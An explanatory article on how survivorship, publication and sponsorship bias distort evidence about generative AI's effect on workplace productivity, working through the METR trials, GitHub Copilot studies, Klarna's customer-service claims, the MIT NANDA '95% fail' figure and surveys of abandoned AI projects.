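# Survivorship and publication bias in the evidence on AI and workplace productivity

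## What AI productivity studies measure and how results go missing

Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, economists, software companies and consultancies have run dozens of studies on how generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) changes the amount and quality of the work people do. Most readers see only some of the results. Managers write case studies about the projects that worked, and researchers have more reason to write up a clear gain than an unclear one. *Survivorship bias* is the error of studying only the projects that lasted or succeeded, because the failures are no longer visible. *Publication bias* is the error that arises when a result's chance of being published depends on what the result is.

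*The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025) is a *meta-analysis*, a statistical pooling of many studies of the same question. It found an average productivity gain of about 33% across the 20 studies whose abstracts give a percentage. Yet *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 89% of executives surveyed in four countries saw no effect on productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. Missing results could explain part of that gap, and so could a difference in what the two figures measure.

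### The usual measures

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) defines productivity as a comparison of the quantity of goods and services produced with the quantity of inputs used to produce them. Labour productivity is real output divided by hours worked, and few studies of AI measure exactly that.

Many time a task instead. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a trial by the AI evaluation organisation METR, define the effect of AI as

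change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so that −50% means the work takes half as long. This is not the same percentage as a rise in output per hour. If a letter that took 60 minutes now takes 40, time has fallen by a third, but output per hour has risen by half. An average that mixes the two scales means little until somebody converts one into the other.

Output counts are easier to collect than times because software logs them. But as Becker and colleagues point out, AI can raise the count without raising productivity, for example when code gets wordier or a programmer splits one batch of changes into three. The result also depends on which stage of production is counted. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and found that autonomous coding agents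 raised commits (saved changes to a body of code) by a cumulative 180%. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, the same research found only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found somewhat more new apps and no increase in total usage. A headline could present any of these figures as the effect of AI on programmers' output.

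Quality has to be graded, and it may not improve when speed does. In *Faster, Higher, Stronger?*, Klier (2026) had 128 knowledge workers from a multinational industrial company do three tasks, either with or without generative AI. The workers with AI were faster at all three, but their work was better only when they packaged knowledge or created something new, and worse when they acquired knowledge. Klier would have found only gains if the study had measured speed alone. Coupé and Wu found gains about 14.5 percentage points larger for measures of quantity than for measures of quality, though the difference could be due to chance.

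Surveys that ask people how much time they save cost the least to run, but their results are the hardest to interpret. One difficulty is that the result depends on whom the study averages over. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports survey results in which working time fell by 3.8% among people who had used generative AI in the preceding week, but by 1.4% across the whole workforce, and about half of the users saved almost no time. Another difficulty is that AI changes which tasks people take on. A researcher may use it to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken far longer by hand, but that nobody would have built by hand. For that reason, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more *value* they create with AI, as well as how much faster they work. In a separate analysis of seven of its own technical staff, METR (2026) estimated that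 tasks done with a coding agent went between 1.5 and 13 times faster, but cautioned that the true productivity multiplier was substantially lower. One reason is that the speedup applies only to part of the work. If a tenth of someone's week goes ten times faster, the week shortens by 9%.

The last measure is output per worker in a whole company, for which Yotzov and colleagues used sales per employee. The gain on one piece of work is a *task-level effect*, and the gain in a company's output per worker is a *firm-level effect*. The two can differ widely even when both are measured perfectly. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI made coding more productive but that the gains did not fully pass through to software output. With AI agents, code review became the bottleneck, as reviews took longer and more updates needed revision.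 Firm-level figures also reflect many factors other than AI. In its technical note on labour productivity, BLS lists capital investment and the use of capacity among the many influences on output per hour.

### Trials, standard errors and null results

Researchers isolate a tool's effect with a *randomised controlled trial*, which assigns the tool to people or tasks by chance so that the groups are otherwise alike. Becker and colleagues asked 16 experienced software developers to list real tasks they planned to do on their own projects, 246 in total, and randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The tools date from the first half of 2025, and METR thinks developers gain more from later ones, but the 39-point gap between belief and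 measurement is reason enough to keep self-reported savings separate from timed ones.

A different set of 246 jobs would have given a somewhat different figure from METR's 19%. The *standard error* measures how much an estimate would vary by chance if researchers repeated the study. By convention, an estimate is statistically significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone would put it that far away only 5% of the time if the true effect were zero. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. METR's interval ran from 2% to 39%, which implies a standard error of roughly 9 percentage points. Intervals this wide are common even in careful trials.

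A *null result* is an estimate whose interval includes zero. It does not prove that the effect is zero. METR (2026) found two in a follow-up trial that began in August 2025. Developers who returned from the earlier study took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Recording both as "no effect" loses much information, especially about the first group, which had only ten developers and for which the most likely value is a sizeable gain.

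### From the pilot to the reader

An insurer that wants to know whether an AI assistant would help its staff might consider four projects: letters to policyholders, call summaries, disputed claims and fraud checks. Six filters can remove projects or their results before someone reads that AI raises productivity in insurance.

The insurer starts with letters and call summaries because its managers expect the assistant to do well there. This selection of which projects start also happens between firms. Yotzov and colleagues found that AI was more common in larger and more productive firms, so a plain comparison of adopters with other firms would credit the technology with advantages the adopters may already have had. Projects that do start may never be measured. Malinga (2026), in *AI adoption surges, but returns remain elusive*, reports a survey, run with the technology business Altron, in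 which 73% of large South African organisations had no tools to assess whether their AI deployments deliver value.

After six months, the insurer drops the call summaries, which staff kept having to correct, and keeps the letters. This creates survivorship bias, because when a visitor later asks how AI is going, the insurer has only the successful project to show.

The insurer now runs a proper trial on the letters and asks for volunteers. *Participant selection* is the error that arises when AI helps the people or tasks in a trial more or less than it would help those left out. Enthusiasts may volunteer because they already use the tool well, or stay away because a trial would force them to do half their work without it. METR had the second problem in its follow-up, where between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI.

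*Sponsorship bias* is the error that arises when whoever pays for or runs a study gains from a particular result, as when the company that sells an AI assistant funds a trial of it and has a say in which work counts. Such ties are common and don't prove error. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, tested ChatGPT on 573 consultants at the firm BCG. Their team included BCG staff and a researcher from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and OpenAI's economic research team helped design the tasks. But they registered their plan in advance and reported the unflattering finding that the consultants showed no sign of having learned anything once the tool was gone. Still, results may vary with who runs the study. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) contrasts METR's independent trial, which measured a slowdown, with an internal study at the AI company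 Anthropic in which staff assessed their own gains as large.

Researchers then decide which results to submit. If the insurer's trial gives a gain of 6% with an interval from −14% to 26%, the analyst may well move on to something else without submitting it. Coupé and Wu suggest that researchers do this because they know significant results attract more interest. The *file drawer* is the usual name for results that people planned or obtained but never made public. Of the 45 studies that Coupé and Wu collected, 31 had abstracts reporting a gain, 12 had mixed findings and two found no significant effect. There could be so few null results because many were never made public or because AI usually helps, and the tally alone cannot show which.

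Lastly, only some of the results that appear are repeated. The insurer's chief executive tells investors about the letters but not the call summaries. According to Fortune, a Financial Times analysis found that 374 companies in the S&P 500 index of large US firms had brought up AI on earnings calls between September 2024 and 2025, and most of them described its effects as entirely positive. Researchers also cite only some results. Coupé and Wu note that the economist Daron Acemoglu, in a 2024 forecast, took the gain per task from the average of two studies.

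### A hundred trials of the same tool

One of these filters can distort the evidence even when nobody cheats. Suppose 100 teams each run a trial of the same assistant. The true gain is 5%, and each trial has a standard error of 10 percentage points, close to that of METR's 2025 trial. The estimates follow a bell curve centered on 5%, so about 31 of the 100 fall below zero and make the tool look harmful. If teams publish only significant positive results, those 31 go unpublished, as do the positive results that fall short of significance.

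To be significant, an estimate must exceed 1.96 × 10 = 19.6%.

That threshold is (19.6 − 5) ÷ 10 = 1.46 standard errors above the true gain. About 7.2% of a normal distribution lies above that point, so about 7 in 100 trials are published.

With a true gain of 5% and a standard error of 10 points, the significance cutoff is 1.46 standard errors above the true gain. The standard bell curve has a height of 0.137 at that point and 0.072 of its area beyond it, a ratio of 1.9. The average of the estimates above the cutoff is the true gain plus the standard error times this ratio, which is 5 + 10 × 1.9, or about 24%.

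In this example, correctly averaging all seven published trials suggests that the tool raises output by 24%, nearly five times the true effect. The 93 unpublished trials average about 3.5%. The published average is too high even though each estimate is an honest measurement from a sound trial.

| True gain | Standard error | Lowest estimate published | Trials published per 100 | Their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
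| 5% | 10 points | 19.6% | 7 | 24% |
| 0% | 10 points | 19.6% | 2 or 3 | 23% |
| 20% | 10 points | 19.6% | 52 | 28% |
| 5% | 2 points | 3.9% | 71 | 6% |

If trials have a standard error of 10 points and only statistically significant gains are published, the published average hardly depends on whether the tool works. It is 23% for a useless assistant and 28% for one that raises output by a fifth. More of the useless assistant's trials would go unpublished, but readers cannot see how many. More precise trials mostly fix the problem, but in a simple trial, cutting the standard error from 10 points to 2 takes about 25 times as many observations.

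Real filters are rarely this strict, and some bias results downwards. A news outlet that covered only significant slowdowns would find, on average, fewer than one in the same 100 trials, and the average loss in such trials would be about 23%. The developers and tasks missing from METR's follow-up were probably those with the most to gain from AI, so METR considers its follow-up figures a likely lower bound on the true speed-up.

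### Reasons for the gap other than bias

Even a complete and unbiased set of trials might not match what executives see. The trials cover particular tasks, often ones that suit the tool, while sales per employee covers everything a company does. The size of the effect may also vary widely between studies, beyond what chance would explain (*heterogeneity*), with a big gain in one occupation and none in another. Use may also be light. The executives in the survey spent about 1.5 hours a week using AI. If their staff did the same, a 33% gain during those hours would add half an hour of work, a little over 1% of a 40-hour week, which few executives would notice in their sales figures.

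## Trace a success story back to the projects it was chosen from

A company can decline to write up a project that disappointed, so survivorship and publication bias affect case studies more than trials. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) is a recent example. Advisers at the cosmetics group used to spend 10 minutes clicking through about 15 screens to issue a discount code, and now they type a prompt. Across cases, handling time fell by 64%. If that held for all of an adviser's work, each adviser could handle nearly three times as many cases a day (1 ÷ 0.36 = 2.8).

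Another company considering similar tools wants to know what usually happens, but L'Oréal's figure is only one of a set of results that the company cannot see. It can recover as much of that set as possible in four steps.

1. Find all the projects the story could have come from. For L'Oréal, that means every brand and country where the group tried AI in customer service.
2. Count the projects the company stopped and, separately, the ones it never measured. Nobody knows yet whether an unmeasured project worked, so it belongs with neither the successes nor the failures.
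3. Find out who chose the story. It may have been the company's press office, the firm that sold the tool, or a journalist who went looking.
4. Look the company up again a year or more later. Check whether staff still use the tool, whether the company still quotes the figure and whether it has hired people back.

An outsider can often do only the last two. A prospective buyer can also ask the seller how many customers signed up more than a year ago and how many of them renewed.

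### Why risky projects look good afterwards

In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), the management scholar Jerker Denrell explained what goes wrong when organisations learn by watching each other. A large fraction of organisations no longer exist, which creates survivorship bias, and books and the business press then concentrate on the successful survivors. Denrell calls the result the undersampling of failure.

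Survivorship bias inflates the apparent benefits of some practices more than others. A safe practice ruins few of the firms that adopt it, so the survivors represent its users fairly well. A risky practice produces more big successes and more ruined firms, but the ruined firms drop out of the sample, leaving mostly successes. Risky practices can therefore seem to improve performance even when their average effect is zero.

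An invented example shows how large the error can be. In 100 firms, an AI assistant drafts replies to customers and staff check them, which cuts customer service costs by 10% in every firm. Another 100 firms let the assistant reply on its own. Costs fall by 40% in 40 of these firms but rise by 20% in the other 60, where staff have to deal with complaints and redo the work. The average saving without checks is 0.4 × 40% − 0.6 × 20% = 4%.

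The 60 firms with higher costs switch the assistant off. A year later, a consultant visits every firm that still uses one and finds that the 100 firms with checks save 10% and the 40 without checks save 40%. The consultant advises clients to drop the checks, although firms with checks did more than twice as well on average once the 60 that quit are counted. All 140 measurements are correct, but they leave out those 60 firms, and visiting more of the surviving users would not fix that.

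The same thing happens with careers, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004). Organisations promote managers who do well and push out those who do badly, so ambitious people may copy the risks of those at the top without seeing that others took the same risks and never got promoted. Denrell thinks better data alone would not fix this, because people judge successes and failures differently even when they are equally well informed about both. Managers who overlook the missing failures also tend to invest too much.

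This argument depends on failures going unreported and on results varying a lot from firm to firm, and it cannot prove that any particular success was luck. L'Oréal's tools may work just as well elsewhere, but we can't tell from the story alone.

### Turning ten stories into a rate

Companies that sell AI often publish collections of customer stories. A customer appears in one only if it has a good result, agrees to publicity and is noticed by the seller's marketing staff, so a customer that cancelled after three months probably won't appear. Because every story is selected this way, a hundred stories are little better than ten as evidence of how often the tool works. The stories are still useful for seeing that a tool can work somewhere and how the customer set it up.

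To calculate a success rate from success stories, a reader needs to know how many projects the stories were chosen from. Suppose a seller publishes ten stories with an average time saving of 40%. The table compares what the stories would mean if they came from 50 projects or from 500, assuming that customers stopped 30% of the projects in both cases and that stopped projects saved no time.

| | 50 projects | 500 projects |
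|---|---|---|
| Success stories | 10 | 10 |
| Stopped | 15 | 150 |
| Still running, result unknown | 25 | 340 |
| Lowest possible success rate | 20% | 2% |
| Highest possible success rate | 70% | 70% |
| Average saving if the unknown projects save nothing | 8% | 0.8% |
| Average saving if the unknown projects save 5% each | 10.5% | 4.2% |

The lowest rate is correct only if every success became a story, which is unlikely. If only half did, there were 20 successes, and the rate is 40% for 50 projects or 4% for 500. The highest rate is correct only if every project still running is a success, which is also unlikely.

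Measuring a small random sample of the projects with unknown results would narrow the range far more than collecting another ten success stories. Suppose the seller with 500 projects measured 30 of the 340 unknown ones, chosen at random, and found that six had worked. That is 20%, which suggests about 68 successes among the 340. Adding the ten published successes gives 78 out of 500, or about 16%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 25%. This estimate is still imprecise, but its range is much narrower than the 2% to 70% possible without the sample.

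### What surveys count as abandoned

Companies rarely publish how many AI projects they have stopped, so people rely on surveys. The most quoted figures come from S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025), based on a survey of 1,006 people in October and November 2024. Respondents whose organisations had AI in production or at the proof-of-concept stage (a small trial version) reported abandoning an average of 46% of their proofs of concept before production. The share of companies abandoning most of their projects was 42%, up from 17% a year earlier.

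The second figure is a share of companies, so it doesn't mean that 42% of AI projects fail. The 46% is an average that gives each company equal weight, so it isn't the share of all projects that companies abandoned. If one company drops both of its two projects and another drops 40 of its 200, the average is 60%, but only 21% of the projects have been dropped. Each answer is one employee's estimate and covers AI of every kind, although the report is about generative AI. The answers leave out projects that companies switched off after launch. Dropping a proof of concept may be a good decision, since a cheap trial is meant to show whether to go on.

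S&P Global's 2026 survey used a different measure. It asked about initiatives begun in the past 12 months and counted those that had been terminated, including systems withdrawn after launch. On average, companies had terminated 26% (S&P Global, 2026). Energy companies and utilities had terminated 34%, including 9% that they had already put into use. *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026) reports that 37% of initiatives across all industries were live and delivering value, which leaves about 37% in between. *Agentic AI Use Cases* (Hanselman and Johnston, 2026), a podcast about the same survey, describes many initiatives as stuck in limited deployment and companies as struggling to measure returns consistently, so probably nobody knows the results of many of the projects in between.

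The drop from 46% to 26% does not show that abandonment fell. What counts has changed, and projects less than a year old have had little time to fail. Suppose that half of all projects eventually stop, always within a year of starting and with equal chance at any point in that year. If companies start projects at a steady pace, those from the past 12 months are six months old on average, and only half of the stops have happened by the time of the survey. The survey would then find 25% terminated, close to S&P Global's 26%, although the true rate was 50%. The real pattern of stops is unknown, so the rate may have fallen, but the 2026 figure is also consistent with a rate that stayed near half.

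Other surveys measure things that are even further from abandonment. PPC Land (2026) reported that, in a survey of 2,145 senior leaders by the consultancy KPMG, nearly half of large organisations had "narrowed, delayed or paused" their use of AI agents after costs began to exceed value. A company that withdrew an agent from one department out of five would be included in that figure. Gartner (2026) found that 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an AI-first approach. The remaining 78% would include a firm that is satisfied with using AI in a single department.

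The Russian news site www1.ru (2026) reported that Russian companies had postponed or closed about 90% of the generative AI pilots they launched in 2025. The underlying survey of 50 of the largest organisations found that 7–10% of projects had reached full-scale use. The rest include pilots that companies are still running or reworking, and experts put the curtailed share at 30–40%.

### Klarna's 700 agents

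The Swedish payments company Klarna shows why the fourth step, looking again later, matters. In February 2024, it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month, equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna said customers were as satisfied as with human agents and the time to resolve a query had fallen from eleven minutes to two.

The figure of 700 was calculated by converting chats into an equivalent number of people. A month is also too short to see whether quality holds up. If the assistant mostly got simple questions, its two minutes can't be fairly compared with the earlier eleven, because the work was different.

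Fifteen months later, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight and that the result was "lower quality". *Vibe Coding*, which traces both statements, reports that Klarna began rehiring people to work alongside the AI. The review also found that the bold productivity claims re-examined after enough time had not held up, and it recommends discounting the others for survivorship bias.

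That advice is sensible, but it rests on very few cases, and Klarna is the clearest of them. Those cases may also overrepresent failures, because reporters have more reason to revisit a claim when a chief executive has a change of mind than when an assistant keeps working as promised. To find out how often such claims fail, someone would have to list the claims made in 2024 and check every one.

The story had changed again by 2026. Chum (2026), in *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna dismissed 700 employees"), an article on a Polish telecoms site, says Klarna found it needed experts for complicated cases, which fits the hybrid model of 2025. But the headline presents an estimate of work done as a number of people fired.

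Klarna still develops AI products. In November 2026, it announced a personal assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage that finds and buys products, in *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026). This is a separate product, so its launch is not evidence about the customer-service assistant. To judge the 2024 claim now, a reader would need the customer-service assistant's current share of chats, and separate cost and satisfaction figures for simple and complicated cases.

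### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

Success stories leave out failures, but a poorly calculated failure rate can make AI look much worse than it is. In *The GenAI Divide*, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote that 95% of organisations were getting zero return from generative AI. They worked with Project NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) initiative that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Between January and June 2025, the team interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives.

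The 95% comes from a chart of how far organisations had got with AI tools built for a specific task. Of all organisations, 60% had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had successfully implemented one. In its article on the report, Fortune (2025) wrote that about 5% of *pilot programmes* achieved rapid revenue growth, and that the research was based on 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. Many other outlets repeated the claim that 95% of pilots fail.

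Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, pointed out that the arithmetic is wrong even on the report's own figures. The 95% includes the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot. Of all organisations, 20% ran a pilot and 5% succeeded, so the success rate among those that ran one was 25%. For general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, 50% of organisations had run a pilot and 40% had implemented a tool, a success rate of 80%.

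The report also defines success inconsistently. Beside the chart, a tool counts as successful if users or executives have said it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, it counts if it went beyond the pilot phase with measurable indicators, and the team measured returns six months after the pilot. The summary describes the successful 5% as extracting millions in value. An assistant that saves each employee an hour a week could meet the appendix's definition without fitting the summary's description. Wiblin objects that a project counts as a failure if it breaks even or becomes profitable in its second year. Challapally and colleagues concede that six months may be too short for complex systems and may understate success.

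The research firm Futuriom, in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025), complained that the report gives no data to support the 95%. LeadDev's *If 95% of generative AI pilots fail, what’s going wrong?* (2025) attributes a similar objection to Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school. The chart gives percentages but not the number of organisations behind each one.

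If the figures come from the 52 interviews, as Wiblin infers, about ten organisations had run a pilot and two or three had succeeded. With three successes out of ten, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The corrected 25% is therefore hardly more reliable than the original 5%, and Wiblin concludes that the study is too weak for us to learn anything new about AI from it, either way.

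Another pair of figures in the report is hard to reconcile with either rate. Challapally and colleagues write that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time and tools built in-house about 33% of the time, so any mixture of the two would succeed at least a third of the time. But a table in the same chapter labels nearly identical numbers as percentages of deployments, which would make them each route's share of successful projects. A reader cannot tell which of the two the team measured.

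Wiblin also notes that all four authors work on AI agents, the remedy the report recommends, and that they disclosed no conflict of interest. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that organisations willing to discuss their difficulties with AI may differ from those that refuse.

The 5% figure also left out much of the AI use that the team had found, because it covered only task-specific tools that employers had evaluated, piloted and put into use. Employees at more than 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. The figure did not include any time those employees saved.

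## Check who paid for a study and who decided to release it

Like the team behind the 95% figure, companies that sell AI tools have a stake in what a study finds, and they run or help run many of the trials that report large gains. Readers therefore have reason to ask four questions about any study.

- Who paid for it? The authors' employers matter as much as the funding note, since a company that lends its staff for a year has paid for the study even if it made no grant.
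- Who ran it? Whoever recruits the participants and sets the task decides much of the result.
- Who held the data? If only the seller has the usage logs, nobody else can repeat the analysis.
- Who could stop publication? Outsiders seldom find out, because a study that somebody stopped leaves nothing to read.

### Shaping a result without falsifying it

If the company that makes the insurer's AI assistant runs the trial on letters to policyholders, it can report every measurement truthfully and still make the gain look larger by choosing a favorable task, comparison, outcome and timing.

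Testing the assistant on routine letters favors the seller more than testing it on replies to disputed claims, because routine letters resemble much of the text the model learned from. The choice of what to compare the assistant with can matter even more. If a clerk needs 60 minutes to write a letter from scratch, 45 with the insurer's existing templates and 40 with the assistant, the assistant saves 33% of the time compared with writing from scratch, but only 11% compared with the templates. A press release can correctly report either figure and leave out the other.

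When choosing an outcome, the seller can count letters written and ignore how many a colleague had to correct. It can also measure in the first month, when staff have just had training and customers have not yet complained. Researchers with no stake in the result face the same choices and sometimes pick conditions that suit AI badly. But a seller's choices are more likely to push the result in one direction, so their small effects add up.

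### The first trial of GitHub Copilot

Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues reported the first controlled trial of Copilot in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub and the fourth for MIT. The trial ran in May and June 2022, just before Copilot went on general sale.

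The team advertised on the freelancing site Upwork and sent out 166 offers, of which 95 programmers accepted. It randomly assigned 45 to work with Copilot and 50 to work without it. Everyone had to write a simple web server in JavaScript that passed twelve automatic tests, and the group without Copilot could still search the internet. In each group, 35 people finished both the task and the survey. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it.

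The 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89%, which is equivalent to doing between 27% more work per hour and about nine times as much. The trial is therefore good evidence that Copilot helped with this task but weak evidence of how much it helped.

Some details of the design could have made the gap larger. The job advertisement named Copilot and mentioned working "with or without the AI help", so the people who didn't get it knew they were working without it. Pay fell in steps from $160 for finishing within 30 minutes to $20 for taking more than 150, so anyone who had passed 150 minutes had no further financial reason to hurry, and the average time without Copilot was longer than that. Four people, all without Copilot, took more than 300 minutes, but Peng and colleagues found that the result held up when they left those four out.

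The times could also be biased against Copilot, because they cover only people who finished, and slightly more people finished with Copilot. If the tool helped some weaker programmers finish, their slow times raised the Copilot group's average, while similar programmers in the other group were not counted.

Peng and colleagues acknowledged that they tested one standard task and did not examine the quality of the code. They chose a standard task because it is easy to measure precisely. That is a sound reason, but Copilot is also well suited to short, self-contained programs, and readers cannot tell from the paper how much each consideration influenced the choice.

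### How far the 55.8% travelled

The figure's meaning began to change in the paper itself. After reporting 55.8% less time, Peng and colleagues discussed what "a 55.8% increase in productivity" would mean for the US economy. Taking 55.8% less time increases output per hour by 126%.

Four months later, Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards (2023) used the figure in *Sea Change in Software Development*, which forecast that AI coding tools could add as much as $1.5 trillion to the world economy by 2030. Thomas Dohmke was GitHub's chief executive, and the other two worked with the consultancy Keystone.AI. The three started from data on 934,533 Copilot users, who accepted about 30% of its suggestions. They described Copilot as contributing about 30% of developers' code, then treated the 30% as a productivity gain. They said this estimate might be conservative, since other studies had found 46% and 55%.

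A programmer who accepts 30% of a tool's suggestions does not necessarily save 30% of their time, because they may type most of the code unaided or rewrite what the tool supplied. Dohmke and colleagues used the 30% to estimate 15 million extra "effective developers" among a projected 45 million, although 30% of 45 million is 13.5 million. They valued each at about $100,000 a year. The 55.8% is not part of this calculation, but it makes the 30% look cautious.

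Researchers kept repeating the figure. Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Dear Diary*, a Microsoft study, noted that people had "touted" the tools as cutting the time programming tasks take by 55%. *Vibe Coding* calls the figure "canonical" and says most of the literature on AI coding and productivity cites it. A later paper by six researchers, two of whom had worked on the original trial, gives it as 58%. In July 2026, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* cited it as evidence that such tools raise productivity. By then the figure was for a four-year-old tool, and current coding agents would almost certainly save more time on a program this small.

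### The same tool in three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), which gives the figure as 58%, is also the best evidence on what Copilot did in ordinary work. Cui and colleagues analysed randomised trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Between 2022 and 2023, each company gave some developers access to Copilot before others. Cui and colleagues found that using Copilot raised the weekly number of pull requests, which are batches of code changes submitted for review, by 26.08% (standard error 10.3 points, 95% interval about 6% to 46%).

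The companies ran the trials to decide whether to adopt the tool. In *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers*, Walsh reports that Mert Demirer insisted that the companies designed the experiments and the academics analysed the data. Two of the six authors worked for Microsoft. Accenture and the manufacturer were customers and had good reason to want an accurate answer, while Microsoft was both customer and seller.

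Microsoft's trial also gets the most weight in the average. The estimated gains were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, with standard errors of 13, 19 and 43 points. Cui and colleagues weighted each estimate by one over its squared standard error, which gives precise trials more weight. Microsoft's trial gets 64% of the weight, Accenture's 30% and the manufacturer's 6%. Only Microsoft's estimate is statistically significant on its own.

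At Microsoft, 8.5% of the developers invited to use Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails months later raised the share to 42.5%. The invitation raised pull requests by 3.9% over the first 29 weeks. To estimate the effect of using Copilot, Cui and colleagues divided that increase by the invitation's effect on use, which averaged about 18 percentage points. That gives 22%, provided that the invitation changed output only by getting people to use Copilot. Their main method also gives more weight to the weeks when use differed most between the groups, which raises Microsoft's figure to 27%.

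The paper therefore contains several answers to the question of how much Copilot helped.

| What the figure measures | Gain in pull requests | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Using Copilot, with more weight on weeks when use differed most (the headline) | 26.1% | 10.3 |
| The same, with an abandoned Accenture trial added | 21.3% | 9.9 |
| Using Copilot, without that weighting | 18.7% | 15.1 |
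| Using Copilot, from changes in developers' output after they adopted it | 6.2% | 1.7 |
| Receiving an invitation to use Copilot (Microsoft and Accenture only) | 4.7% | 3.6 |

The 6.2% figure looks the most precise, but it does not rely on random assignment alone, so it could be wrong if the developers who chose to adopt Copilot were also changing in other ways. A manager deciding whether to buy licences may care most about the last row, since it includes people who ignore the tool. Cui and colleagues think the effect of using the tool is becoming the better guide as more developers adopt coding assistants. The abstract gives the largest of the five figures, all of which are legitimate.

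The abandoned trial began at Accenture in April 2023, the same month the company laid off 19,000 people, including 42% of the developers taking part. Microsoft did not log all the usage data because it regarded the trial as over. Among the 204 developers who remained, pull requests fell by 39%, with a standard error of 37 points. The estimate assumes that nobody in the comparison group used Copilot before October 2023. A result this uncertain deserves little weight, but it was the only negative one, and leaving it out raises the pooled gain by almost five points. Readers can calculate this only because Cui and colleagues included the trial in an appendix.

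The trials had no public plan in advance. Peng (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work*, registered them in October 2024, five months after the study's end date, and listed six primary outcomes without ranking them, so the registration cannot show that pull requests were always meant to be the main measure. Commits rose by 14% and builds (attempts to compile the code) by 38%, which gives some reassurance, since someone looking for the biggest number would have picked builds.

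Peng marked the data as not public in the registry. The journal Management Science, which later published *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, offers data files with the article. Outsiders still can't see the code, which the academics never had.

### Which differences come from design

The headline figures of 55.8% and 26% are on different scales. Completing 26% more tasks a week means spending about 21% less time on each, so the fair comparison is between 55.8% and 21%.

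The whole gap could come from moving from a coding exercise to a working week, where developers spend much of their time on other things. Butler and colleagues cite research in which developers spent 21% of their time coding and the rest on email, meetings and other work. If Copilot cut coding time by 55.8% and changed nothing else, time per task would fall by about 12% (0.21 × 55.8) and output would rise by 13%. This is less than Cui and colleagues found, but within their interval.

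The studies also differed in whom they tested. Most of the freelancers lived in India and Pakistan and had about six years' experience, while the companies' developers worked on large existing products. At Microsoft, the estimated gains were 27% to 39% for newer employees and 8% to 13% for those who had been there longer, though chance could explain the difference.

Sponsorship is a poor explanation for the drop between the two studies, since Microsoft took part in both and two researchers worked on both papers. Sponsorship may still have raised both figures. The small, self-contained program chosen for the first trial favoured Copilot, and the email inviting Microsoft's developers to use Copilot introduced it as a productivity tool.

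Google, which sells AI tools, also reported a modest result from a trial on its own engineers. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) found that developers with AI were about 21% faster. Three randomised studies with a seller's involvement thus range from 21% to 56% on roughly comparable measures of speed, so something other than a seller's involvement must explain the spread. METR's 19% slowdown doesn't show how independence affects results, because METR also tested different tools, on experienced developers working in projects they already knew well.

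### Surveys of a seller's own users

Sellers also ask people how much time AI saves them. OpenAI published such a figure in late 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports it as 40 to 60 minutes a day for users of OpenAI's products. Gizmodo reports it as what AI could save "the average worker", which is a much larger claim because many workers do not use AI.

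*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) drew on an independent Northeastern University survey of 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. In the survey, 55% of workers did not use AI for work even once a month, while 33% did use it and said it saved them at least an hour a week. The 9% who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. OpenAI's figure comes to three to five hours over a five-day week. That is plausible for regular users, a fifth of whom reported saving eight hours or more in the Northeastern survey, but it does not represent the workforce as a whole.

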